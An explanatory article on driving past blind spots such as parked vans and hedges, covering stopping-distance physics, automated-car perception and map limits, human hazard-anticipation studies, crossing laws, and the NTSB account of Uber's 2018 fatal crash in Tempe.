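# Driving Where the View Is Blocked: Blind Driveways, Obscured Crosswalks and Automated Cars

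## What drivers and automated cars cannot see

On a residential street, a tall hedge beside a driveway can keep a passing driver and someone backing out from seeing each other. At a crosswalk, a van stopped at the curb just before the crossing can hide a child who is about to step into the road. In both places the road ahead looks clear, and usually no one is about to enter it.

Occlusion occurs when an object or the shape of the road blocks a line of sight, so that neither a person nor a sensor can detect what lies behind it. Careful drivers slow down near occluders, such as the hedge and the van, because of what might be behind them. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a car without a human driver within set areas and conditions, does so only if its engineers have built or trained it to. Its sensors detect only what is in view, and its map may not include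 the driveway or the crossing. Engineers use the term "ego vehicle" for the car whose perception and planning they are discussing.

### Fixed and moving occluders

Walls, hedges and the crests of hills are static occluders. The area they hide changes only as the ego vehicle moves and is much the same every day, so local drivers learn it and engineers can work it out in advance. Buses and queues of traffic are moving occluders. When a bus pulls away from its stop, the area it hides moves with it, and gaps in a queue of cars open and close as the queue creeps forward. A cyclist who keeps pace with a truck can stay hidden behind it for a whole block. A parked van falls between the two types, because it stays still while the car passes but may not have been there the day before.

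*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three recent crashes in which a large vehicle hid another road user from a driverless car run by Waymo, an American robotaxi company. In October 2023 a Waymo vehicle collided with a passenger car that had been hidden by a city bus at a San Francisco intersection. In February 2024 a delivery truck in the same city hid a cyclist. Two months later, in Phoenix, an SUV that had stopped in the next lane hid a vehicle turning left across the Waymo car's path. The injuries were minor and the collision reports assign no blame. The other road users also failed to avoid the collisions, which suggests that the situations were hard for human drivers too.

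The more of an object is covered, the less information sensors capture, as Ruan, Cui and colleagues explain in *A Review of Occluded Objects Detection in Real Complex Scenarios*. Software can still use the visible part when a pedestrian's head shows above a hood or half a car sticks out from behind a truck. Some of the methods in their review recognize a vehicle from separate parts, such as the roof or one side, and others fill in the missing portion of a laser scan. None of these methods work when an object is completely hidden, which is the harder problem for a car about to pass a van.

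### Stopping within the distance in view

The basic precaution for British drivers is Rule 126 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, which is to choose a speed at which the car can "stop well within the distance you can see to be clear". Simple physics gives the maximum speed for a given sight distance.

Stopping distance has two parts. During the reaction delay *t*, the car carries on at its speed *v* and covers *v·t*. It then brakes at a deceleration *a* and covers a further *v²/(2a)*. Together:

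d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The braking part grows with the square of the speed, so a car going twice as fast needs four times the distance once the brakes are on. The same equation also yields the highest speed that is safe for a given view. With the visible distance as *d*, it rearranges to v² + 2atv − 2ad = 0, and the positive solution is

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad)

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) takes about 13 m to stop once it starts braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 20 m before braking, so stopping takes 33 m in all. An automated car with a delay of 0.3 seconds travels 4 m before braking, so it stops in about 17 m.

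The braking figure and the driver's delay are close to what instruments have recorded in ordinary cars. Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025), in *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, analyzed crashes and near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,400 drivers on their everyday trips. The drivers took 1.3 seconds on average to react, and the slowest tenth took 2.2 seconds or more. In urban and other low-speed settings they braked at 22.8 ft/s² (about 7 m/s²) on average. But a driver who takes 2.2 seconds to react and brakes at 15 ft/s² (4.6 m/s²), the tenth percentile for braking in the same data, needs about 49 m to stop from 30 mph.

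Road designers plan for people like that. TxDOT's *4.11.1 Stopping Sight Distance*, part of the Texas transportation department's design guidance, assumes a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking at only 11.2 ft/s² (3.4 m/s²), which lets drivers keep control of the steering on a wet road. At 30 mph, a driver therefore needs 200 ft (61 m) of clear view. Savolainen and his co-presenters propose cutting this distance to 165 ft (50 m) on low-speed urban roads. Few drivers passing a parked van can count on anything close to 50 m of clear road beyond it.

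There is less evidence for the 0.3 seconds. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues, 2026) measured 277 milliseconds from sensor to action on a student team's driverless racing car, but that car looks for colored cones on a closed track, which is far easier than finding pedestrians on a street. Larger neural networks can take longer. In simulator tests, *SWIFT* (2026) delayed each driving command while the simulated car continued under the previous one. The system scored 75.6 out of 100 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 with 500 milliseconds, and 11.3 with a full second, when the car succeeded on fewer than 1 percent of routes. Part of the drop came from the test setup, because a system with a one-second delay could also make only one decision per second. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a computer's reaction as instant. An ADS may also wait for more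 than one look before it acts on a faint detection, which adds to the delay.

Here are the highest speeds from which a car can stop within a given view, rounded to the nearest mile per hour, with braking at 7 m/s² throughout:

| Visible distance | 1.5 s delay | 0.7 s delay | 0.3 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 7 mph | 11 mph | 15 mph |
| 10 m | 12 mph | 18 mph | 22 mph |
| 20 m | 21 mph | 28 mph | 33 mph |
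| 40 m | 34 mph | 43 mph | 48 mph |

The middle column is for a driver who expects trouble. In the test-track studies that Savolainen and colleagues summarize, drivers who knew that an obstacle or an alarm was coming reacted in 0.55 to 0.78 seconds. A driver who sees the van and thinks a child may be behind it therefore benefits from both a lower speed and a faster reaction. Delay matters most where the view is shortest. With 5 m in view, the car with the 0.3-second delay can go more than twice as fast as the driver who needs 1.5 seconds, but with 40 m in view it can go only about 40 percent faster.

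The distance in the formula runs to the nearest point on the car's path that a hidden person could reach before the car has gone by. Even if the lane looks empty for 100 m past the van, that point is just past the van's front bumper.

The time available is also short. A child running out at 2.8 m/s would cover 1.5 m between the edge of the van and the path of the car in about half a second. That speed is realistic. In *How Long Does It Take to Stop?*, Tomasch, Hoschopf and colleagues (2025) timed 93 children aged six to ten, who averaged between 2.7 and 3.2 m/s, depending on age, when asked to run as they would on a road. The researchers think the children had not reached full speed when they passed the timing beams, so the actual time may be shorter than half a second.

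A car at 30 mph covers about 7 m in that half second. The driver with the 1.5-second delay has not yet touched the brake, and the automated car has been braking for less than a quarter of a second and has slowed only from 13.4 to 11.8 m/s. If the child appeared 10 m ahead, the automated car reaches the crossing point at about 22 mph and the human driver at the full 30. If the automated car had passed the van at 20 mph, it would have stopped in time, within 8.4 m. A driver with the 1.5-second delay would have had to slow to 12 mph before passing the van to do the same.

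Sounding the horn does not solve the problem either. When Tomasch's team sounded a stop signal at an unpredictable moment, running children traveled another 1.7 to 1.85 m on average before stopping, which is more than the 1.5 m between the van and the car's path. Steering wide helps more. If the car passes 3 m from the edge of the van, the child needs just over a second to reach its path, and the automated car can use most of the extra time for braking.

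### From sensors to steering

These calculations assume that the car begins to react as soon as the child appears. To react earlier, it would have to act on something its sensors have not detected, which the usual design of an automated car makes difficult. Most systems divide the work into stages, each of which relies on the output of the one before. The example of the child behind the van helps to show how this works.

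Cameras record images. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves, but it measures the speed of other objects directly and copes better with bad weather. Ruan's group says radar has some ability to detect objects behind obstacles, though this fades with distance, and that cars mostly use it to measure range and speed. Light does not pass through the body of a van, so cameras and lidar detect the van but not a child behind it.

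Next, detection software turns the raw data into a list of objects, each with a type, a size and a position. The hidden child has produced no data, so the list does not include the child. Nothing signals an error, because the list is the same as it would be if the sidewalk were empty.

Tracking software then links detections from one moment to the next, so it can follow each object and record its speed and history. If the child was visible a few seconds ago, before walking behind the van, the software may keep estimating where the child is now. Designers must choose how long it should do this without new evidence. The software can also lose track of a person who is right up against the car.

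Prediction estimates where each tracked object will go over the next few seconds. Nyberg and colleagues point out that many prediction models predict only the most likely future, handle rare events poorly and often ignore road users who might emerge from hidden areas. The planner then picks a path and speed that avoid the predicted movements while keeping the ride smooth and the trip short, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. If the predictions leave out a child hidden by a van, the plan that best meets these goals is to drive past the van at the speed limit, even though each stage has correctly processed the objects it was given.

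Some newer cars replace the chain with an end-to-end driving model, a neural network trained to turn sensor data directly into a driving path. But Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BeyondSight* that in most such models, the internal representation of a road user fades or vanishes once it is completely hidden, and the model then plans only around the road users still in view.

The usual training data make the problem worse. Papais and his co-authors studied nuScenes, a widely used collection of 1,000 driving scenes, each about 20 seconds long. They estimate that about 30 percent of the road users in it are completely unobservable at any given moment, meaning that neither lidar nor radar gets any return from them. Occlusion accounts for only part of that share, which also includes road users who are too far away or outside the sensors' field of view. The researchers had to reconstruct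 many of the missing positions from what the sensors recorded before and after. Standard practice drops these road users from both training and scoring. A model that correctly guesses that a pedestrian is still behind a bus loses points, because the guess counts as a false alarm.

Most current perception systems for automated cars combine sensor data from many moments, or frames. The survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) covers a family of methods that use past observations and motion to infer that a briefly hidden object is still there. *Occupancy Learning with Spatiotemporal Memory* (Leng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a stored memory of the entire scene, which reduced flicker by 29 percent between successive estimates of which space is occupied. Critics sometimes call automated cars' perception "per-frame", meaning that the software detects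 objects from one moment's data without any memory of earlier moments. That description is out of date if taken literally, but a system's memory can still be too short or lose an object once the sensors stop confirming it.

Better memory solves only part of the problem. Papais and colleagues designed their system to remember hidden road users, and it raised the detection score for unobservable ones from 0 to 0.249 out of 1. Memory also helps only with road users the car has already seen. It cannot help the car detect a child who has been standing behind a van since before the car turned into the street.

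To account for that child, the software has to reason about space that looks empty only because the sensors' view of it is blocked. Engineers can have the planner treat a hidden area as if it might contain someone, often by placing a hypothetical road user there. This sets *d* to the edge of the hidden area, so the car slows down before anyone appears. *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) explains that planners that assume the worst about every hidden area can guarantee safety if their assumptions hold, but they often "freeze" in dense traffic, where something is always out of sight. Other planners weigh the chance that someone is there against the delay, and may creep forward to get a better view. Both kinds rely heavily on the map to identify which hidden areas call for caution.

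### What the map supplies, and what it lacks

Many automated cars carry a high-definition (HD) map, a detailed stored map that the car compares with what it senses. It typically holds the lanes and how they connect, along with crosswalks, traffic lights and intersections (*Diff-Net*, 2021). The car uses it to locate itself, predict where others will drive and follow local traffic rules. The map can also supply facts that an occluder hides from the sensors. If the van covers the paint of the crosswalk, the map still shows the crosswalk, and the planner can slow the car down.

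The stored map helps only with the places of conflict it contains. A place of conflict missing from the map is an unmapped hazard, and a place can be missing in three ways.

Some hazards were never mapped. Mapmakers choose what to include and may leave out a private driveway behind a hedge. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes people marking road geometry by hand to the centimeter and then checking the result. The expense of this work discourages mapmakers from adding features without an obvious use.

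Other hazards appear after the map survey, as cities move crosswalks and rebuild awkward intersections. *Mind the map!* (2023) considers a company that saves money by updating its maps only every few years. Good evidence on how cars cope with such changes is scarce, because real changes are rare and come without warning. *Mind the map!* therefore imitated them by taking accurate maps, deleting half of the crosswalks and lane dividers, adding a few false crosswalks and warping the result slightly. *Trust, but Verify* (2022) introduced the first public dataset of real changes to city streets and found that spotting a change is hard even for people, who must compare every nearby feature of the street with every nearby item on the map.

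The remaining hazards are temporary, such as construction that closes a lane for a week or a traffic jam that leaves a gap at the mouth of an alley for a minute or two. In the online mapping study, researchers could not get any valid map of a construction area on their own campus.

Each of these gaps needs a different remedy. A new survey puts a relocated crosswalk back on the map, but it adds driveways only if someone decides they belong there. No survey is quick enough to record an opening in a traffic jam, so the car has to recognize it for itself. Occlusion makes all of this harder because the car can notice an error in its map only if it can see the place in question. A van that hides a child can also hide the fresh paint of a new crosswalk.

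A legal crosswalk can also be unmarked. In Texas, pedestrians have one wherever a sidewalk would continue across an intersecting road, according to TxDOT's *19.1.3 Relationship to Other Policies, Laws, and Regulations*. Between intersections, only markings create a legal crosswalk. Markings are also a poor guide to how dangerous a crosswalk is. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Effects of Marked Versus Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations* (2005) compared five years of pedestrian crashes at 1,000 marked crosswalks and 1,000 similar unmarked ones, none with a signal or stop sign facing the traffic. On two-lane roads, markings alone made no difference to the crash rate. On multilane roads with more than about 12,000 vehicles a day, marked crosswalks without other improvements had a higher crash rate than unmarked ones.

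The study's crash data are decades old and it could not assign markings at random, but its results give little reason to be cautious only at painted crossings. A map based only on painted markings would omit the unmarked legal crosswalks at ordinary street corners. In Texas, a gap between two stopped cars in the middle of a block is not a legal crosswalk, but people step out of such gaps anyway.

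## Human drivers at a crosswalk hidden by a parked truck

Automated cars are usually judged against human drivers, so it matters how many drivers allow for a person they cannot see. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts tested this in a driving simulator. In one scene, a truck parked at the right-hand curb of a two-lane suburban street, just before a marked crosswalk, hides anyone who has begun to cross in front of it. Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues (2003), in *The Use of Eye Movements to Evaluate the Effects of Driver Age*, recorded whether drivers looked at the truck's front left edge, where a pedestrian would first come into view.

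The 72 participants formed three groups of 24: new drivers aged 16 or 17 with no more than six months' experience, drivers aged 19 to 29, and drivers aged 60 to 75. Each sat in a real sedan facing three screens that spanned 150 degrees, and wore a headset that tracked their eyes 60 times a second. They followed a lead car through 16 risky scenes separated by ordinary road. No pedestrian stepped out from behind the truck, because the researchers worried that drivers surprised once would start looking for more surprises. The experiment therefore shows how people drive when no earlier surprise has made them more watchful.

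Only 9.5 percent of the new drivers looked past the edge of the truck, compared with 28.6 percent of the 19- to 29-year-olds and 57.1 percent of the oldest group. These are small numbers of people. The percentages match 2, 6 and 12 drivers out of 21, and only the difference between the youngest and oldest groups was statistically significant. But the groups came out in the same order in other scenes where something blocked the view:

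| Scene and what counted as a good response | 16–17 | 19–29 | 60–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck parked before a crosswalk: looked past its edge | 9.5% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| Truck in the next lane waiting to turn left: looked past its edge | 4.5% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Oncoming truck waiting to turn left: looked past its edge | 13.6% | 35.0% | 70.0% |
| Hedge hiding the sidewalk at a stop sign: stopped at the line | 45.5% | 59.1% | 95.7% |

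Pradhan, Pollatsek and Fisher report in *Comparison of Trained and Untrained Novice Drivers' Gaze Behavior* that, averaged across all 14 scenes with usable data, the new drivers responded well 35.1 percent of the time, the middle group 50.3 percent and the oldest 66.2 percent.

Drivers might have noticed the gap in front of the truck from the corner of an eye without looking at it. The researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, because people who notice something at the edge of their vision usually look at it next. More importantly, the drivers who looked most, those over 60, were not the safest on real roads. Their fatality rate was about the same as that of drivers in their early twenties, and the researchers suggest that the extra looking makes up for weaker eyesight and slower reactions. Even so, more than 40 percent of the oldest group did not look past the truck. Waymo's NIEON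 model represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, so it assumes more attention than many drivers in the simulator showed.

### Looking, slowing and moving over

Looking is one part of what psychologists call hazard anticipation. *Training for the unexpected* (Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes, 2026) uses the Dutch researcher Willem Vlakveld's definition, in which a driver recognizes a situation that could lead to a crash, predicts how it might develop, feels the risk, and acts to leave enough margin to avoid a crash if the hazard turns out to be real.

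The driver first has to recognize this type of place, a crosswalk with something tall right before it. The driver then looks at the truck's front edge, slows down or moves away from the truck, and holds a foot over the brake to shorten reaction time.

Looking gives the driver less warning than one might expect. Suppose the driver's eyes are *y* meters to the left of the truck's side, and a pedestrian is standing *q* meters beyond the front of the truck and *p* meters in from its outer edge. The line of sight past the truck's front corner reaches the pedestrian only once the driver's eyes are within

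x = y·q/p

meters of that corner. If the car passes 1 m from the truck, the eyes of a driver sitting on the left are about 2.4 m from the truck's side. For a pedestrian 1 m ahead of the truck and 1 m in from its edge, *x* is then also 2.4 m. The car's front bumper is about 2 m ahead of the driver's eyes, so by this time it is almost level with the front of the truck. Moving over by another meter adds only one meter of view, and in the simulator scene an oncoming car left less room to do even that. A driver who waits to see someone before slowing down has waited too long.

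There is much less evidence on how much drivers slow down near occluders than on where they look. Pradhan's 2003 paper mentions an earlier test of the scene with the truck waiting to turn left. None of the untrained young drivers braked, and only 30 percent did after a computer course on road risks. *Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior* found that drivers usually acted early when a hazard was in view but were worse at perceiving vehicles and pedestrians that were still hidden. Crash reports show a similar pattern. In 2003 James and Scott McKnight reviewed 2,000 police reports of crashes involving drivers aged 16 to 19. They attributed about 43 percent to a failure to search the road properly and 21 percent to going too fast for the conditions. Only about 1 percent involved speeds above 70 mph, so most of the drivers going too fast for the conditions were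 driving at ordinary speeds.

### Teaching people where to look

The Massachusetts group then tried to teach the skill with a computer course called Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT). In an early version, trainees saw a road scene from above. They dragged a yellow oval onto any area that might hide something important and a red circle onto the spot they should keep watching. For the parked truck, the oval belonged in front of the truck and the circle just to the left of its front edge. In a later version, trainees saw photographs taken from the driver's seat, each for three seconds, and clicked wherever they would look. After a wrong answer, they saw the scene from above with an explanation and tried again, up to five times.

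Pradhan and colleagues tested 22 learner drivers in the simulator, half of whom had taken the course. The trained learners looked at the risky areas 53.2 percent of the time, and the others 29.6 percent. The researchers also checked whether the course had simply taught people to look around more. On stretches with no special risk, trained drivers looked to the right 24.7 percent of the time, not much more than the 18.2 percent for untrained drivers. In scenes where the danger was on the right, the figures were 57.4 and 37.1 percent. Both groups looked right more often when the danger was there, and the increase was larger for the trained drivers, but with 11 people in each group that difference could be due to chance.

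The effect carried over to real roads. Taylor, Masserang and colleagues, in *Long-Term Effects of Hazard Anticipation Training on Novice Drivers*, sent 28 teenagers who had been licensed for about a month around a 13-mile route in Greenfield, Massachusetts. An instructor with a second brake pedal sat beside them. Fifteen of the teenagers had taken RAPT, and the other 13 had read a pamphlet on road signs. The researchers scored their eye movements at up to 11 places on the route and repeated the drive about eight months later:

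| Group | Looked correctly, right after training | Looked correctly, about 8 months later |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Road-sign pamphlet | 47.3% | 37.7% |
| Experienced drivers, aged 26 to 55 | 81.6% | not tested |

The benefit lasted through the months in which new drivers crash most, though the trained teenagers never caught up with the experienced drivers. It also extended to types of scene the course had not covered, where the trained group was 16 percentage points ahead. The researchers concluded that new drivers mean well but do not know where to look. Some drivers did not return for the second drive, but those who did had scored about the same on the first drive as the full groups. Yahoodik (2020) repeated the simulator test with 41 drivers aged 18 to 21. RAPT again helped, even when a visible pedestrian started moving at the same moment and might have drawn the driver's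 eyes away from the hidden area.

It is harder to show whether looking in the right place prevents crashes. Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016) recruited 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 at six California licensing offices, just after they had passed the road test, for *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*. Each office alternated weekly between giving new drivers a shortened version of RAPT and giving them only its opening test. The trained drivers spotted an average of 2 of the 9 hazards before the course and 6.8 afterward.

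Over the following year, trained drivers had 0.082 crashes each and the comparison group had 0.089, a difference small enough to be chance. Trained young men had 23.7 percent fewer crashes than untrained young men, a statistically significant difference. Trained young women had 10.7 percent more crashes than untrained young women, but that difference was not significant. The researchers had planned to compare the sexes but had no reason to expect opposite results, and a driver's score on the course did not predict crashes. The result for men is therefore weak evidence that RAPT prevents crashes. The trial was also a hard test of the course, because trainees spent an average of only eight minutes on the lessons and the crash counts included collisions of every kind.

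In a Dutch study, Kuipers and colleagues followed 2,372 people who had learned to drive partly in a simulator between 2008 and 2023. Some had about four hours of hazard training, which included virtual crashes when they made mistakes. Of this group, 64 percent passed the driving exam on the first attempt, compared with 52 percent of the others, and they needed about four fewer hours of lessons on the road. But about one driver in ten in each group reported an accident in the first year after getting a license.

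The drivers reported their own accidents, and only 124 trained drivers gave first-year figures. The groups were not random, because the control group had used simulators that did not offer the training. The lead author works for Green Dino, which developed the training and supplied the data, so the disappointing result is easier to believe. The researchers distinguish knowing where a hazard may be from the habit of keeping a safe margin, which depends more on emotion and personality. They suggest that teaching larger margins may do more lasting good. At the truck, too, looking in the right place helps little unless the driver has already slowed down.

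NHTSA, the American road safety agency, gives hazard-perception training two stars out of five for effectiveness. It cites a review of 19 studies that all found that trained young drivers improved, but none of the studies counted crashes. It also cites evidence that new drivers who failed a hazard-perception test when they got their license were more likely to crash in the following year.

### The multiple-threat crash

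A car that stops to let someone cross can hide that person as well as a parked truck can. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center (PBIC, 2018) describes a "multiple threat" crash as one in which a vehicle hits a pedestrian who is crossing in front of stopped or slowing traffic in another lane going the same way. The center says it is unclear how often police recognize this pattern, since there may be no witnesses, so official counts may be too low.

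This crash is different because the first driver's courtesy brings the pedestrian into danger. A woman who was hit by a minivan in front of a school told the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) that she had started across after a car stopped for her. "What I didn't see at all was another driver passing the stopped car," she said.

The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) describe the best case for a pedestrian crossing a four-lane road with a median island. The driver in the right lane sees the pedestrian and stops. The pedestrian remembers that another car may be coming in the left lane, looks or listens for it, and waits until it has slowed. The second driver notices the first car braking, assumes it has stopped for someone, and slows enough to be able to stop if a person steps out. This fails if the second driver thinks the stopped car is waiting to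 turn, or if the pedestrian takes one driver's wave as permission to cross both lanes.

A driver who sees another car stopped at a crosswalk has evidence that someone may be crossing, because cars rarely stop there for no reason. Few new drivers seem to use this evidence. One scene in the California trial showed a four-lane road where cars in the left lane hid a mid-block crosswalk. Of 5,114 new drivers who took the opening test, only 14 percent clicked on the hidden area. After the course, 70 percent of the trainees did. An automated car could draw the same conclusion, but only if its software treats the stopped car as a sign that someone may be crossing and not merely as an obstacle in another lane.

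Road markings can improve the view. In the formula above, *q* is the distance between the front of the stopped car and the pedestrian's path, and *x* grows in proportion to it. Suppose the second driver's eyes are 3 m from the side of the stopped car, and the pedestrian, still in front of that car, is 1 m from emerging past the same side. If the first car stops 1 m from the pedestrian's path, the second driver first sees the pedestrian when the front of their own car is 2 m from that path. With a reaction delay of 1.5 seconds, the driver could stop in time only at 3 mph or less. If the first car stops 6 m back, at a yield line painted ahead of the crosswalk, the distance rises to 22 m and the safe speed to 22 mph. This is why the guidelines recommend advance yield or stop lines, though a line helps only if the first driver stops at it.

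Multiple-threat crashes may help explain why, in the FHWA comparison of crossings, marked crosswalks did worse than unmarked ones on busy multilane roads but not on two-lane roads. These crashes normally require two lanes in the same direction, which a two-lane road does not have. Other factors, such as longer crossings and faster traffic, could also explain the pattern.

Many traffic codes address this problem. Texas forbids drivers to pass a vehicle that has stopped at a crosswalk for a pedestrian. In Britain, drivers approaching a crossing may not overtake the vehicle nearest to it. They also may not park on the zigzag lines on either side, so a truck could not legally park where the one in the simulator stood.

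### When the car itself blocks the view

The posts on either side of a car's windshield, called A-pillars, are thick enough to hide a pedestrian from the driver. In *Vehicle blind zones and pedestrian safety at intersections*, Jagtap and Jermakian (2025) measured this effect by simulating the blind zones of 20 vehicles in four intersection layouts: a baseline, one with narrow lanes, one with wide lanes and one with an offset crosswalk. The simulated cars went straight or turned at 15 to 25 km/h (9 to 16 mph), while pedestrians crossed from either side at 0.8 to 1.8 m/s.

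Left turns were the worst case, with pedestrians approaching from the driver's side hidden for an average of 1.7 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for those from the passenger's side. A car moving at 20 km/h covers more than 9 m in 1.7 seconds. The pillar can hide a walking person for so long because the car turns as the person moves, which can keep the pillar between the driver and the person.

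Slowing down does not solve this problem by itself, because pedestrians stayed hidden longest when the car was slow and they were walking fast. Faster cars, however, left the driver less time to react once the person appeared. Intersection layout and the tightness of the turn also affected these times. The total size of a vehicle's blind zone, which ranged from 242 to 478 m², did not predict how long a pedestrian stayed hidden, and the researchers point to details such as pillar dimensions. A driver can lean forward to see around a pillar, but this does not reveal a person behind a parked truck.

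### The duty to stop within the visible distance

The British Highway Code advises drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. Breaking this rule is not an offense in itself, but a court can take it into account. Germany's traffic regulations make the same duty binding. On roads so narrow that a car could endanger oncoming traffic, they require drivers to be able to stop within half the distance they can see. Ohio and Pennsylvania also forbid people to drive too fast to stop within the "assured clear distance ahead".

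Courts do not apply the duty to every hidden space beside the road, which would force drivers to crawl past each parked truck. In Ohio, a driver who hits something has broken the rule only if it was ahead in the driver's path, was standing still or moving in the same direction, was reasonably discernible and did not appear suddenly. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a truck does not meet those conditions. German courts likewise apply the duty to obstacles in the lane ahead, not to people who enter it from the side without warning. On the autobahn at night, German law also lets drivers using low beams go faster than their lights alone would allow if, for example, they can clearly see the tail lights of the car ahead and keep enough distance from it. Many American courts excuse a driver who reacts reasonably to a sudden emergency that the driver did not cause.

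A driver who falls within one of these exceptions can still be at fault, because the general duty of care remains. In Britain, this means driving as a "careful and competent" person would, and such a person might slow down for someone who is not yet in view. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl in Scotland had got off a school minibus and stepped out from behind it into the path of a car that had not slowed from about 50 mph. The trial judge held her 90 percent responsible for her injuries, an appeal court reduced this to 70 percent, and the UK Supreme Court reduced it to 50 percent. All three courts accepted that the driver should have slowed down in case a child stepped out.

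## Crossings that are on no map: Tempe in 2018 and stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026

The girl in *Jackson v Murray* crossed where there was no crosswalk, and the courts still expected the driver to allow for her. An ADS that uses a stored map to predict where people will cross needs some other basis for allowing for them elsewhere. In two cases, automated cars responded badly at places that no map marks as a crossing, though a blocked view was not the main problem in either. In Tempe, Arizona, nothing stood between the car and the woman it killed. In Atlanta, Georgia, and Austin, Texas, Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove past them.

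### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. The car, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own ADS, was driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The ADS was a prototype, and Uber changed the parts that failed before it resumed road tests in December 2018.

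Uber's cars could drive themselves only on routes the company had mapped in advance. The nearest crosswalk was 380 ft (116 m) north of the crash site, and signs on the median told pedestrians to use it. But the median had an X-shaped area of red brick that looked like a footpath leading to the road. The city replaced the brick with rocks after the crash.

Uber had plenty of evidence that people crossed the road outside crosswalks. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company used motorized dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for jaywalkers, but the software's designers made no provision for them.

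The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 ft (107 m) ahead, and the NTSB found that the operator had a clear line of sight to her from then on. Four nights later, police had an officer in similar dark clothes stand near the median with a bicycle, under the same streetlights. A colleague driving the Volvo slowly toward the site could see the officer from 637 ft (194 m) away.

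### How the software kept losing her path

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and a "goal" that depended on the object's type. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. A pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk also had no goal, although the software might still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

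Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. The NTSB's timeline shows how often that happened:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
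| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road from left to right the whole time. Each time the software relabeled her, it ignored her earlier positions and treated her as standing still. When a label lasted long enough for the software to estimate her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a car or bicycle would. Her positions alone, without any label, showed that she was heading into the path of the SUV.

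It is hard to determine how much the map contributed to the crash. The NTSB wrote that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that the design did not include "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." If so, the lack of a mapped crosswalk affected how the software labeled her. But the rule that withheld a goal from pedestrians outside crosswalks never applied, because the software never labeled her a pedestrian. And if it had kept her earlier positions, it might have predicted the crossing under any label. The reliance on crosswalks and the loss of her earlier positions made each other worse, and the crash data cannot separate their effects.

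The confusion used up the time in which the car could have stopped. The car was still about 50 m away 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, but even so the car needed only about 42 m to stop from the speed it was travelling.

### The last second and the people in charge

When the software placed the woman in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 m from her, too close to stop. The software then delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression." Engineers had added the delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

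After the pause, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. It sounded the alert and began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact, and it hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the pause alone would not have helped much. Under the 5 m/s³ limit, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left. A car that began braking then would still have reached her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have cut the speed to about 23 mph. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that the earlier seconds of misclassification did more harm than the final second of waiting.

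The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber turned it off whenever the ADS was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are a best case.

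Uber's main safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. During the trip, she looked down toward the center console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

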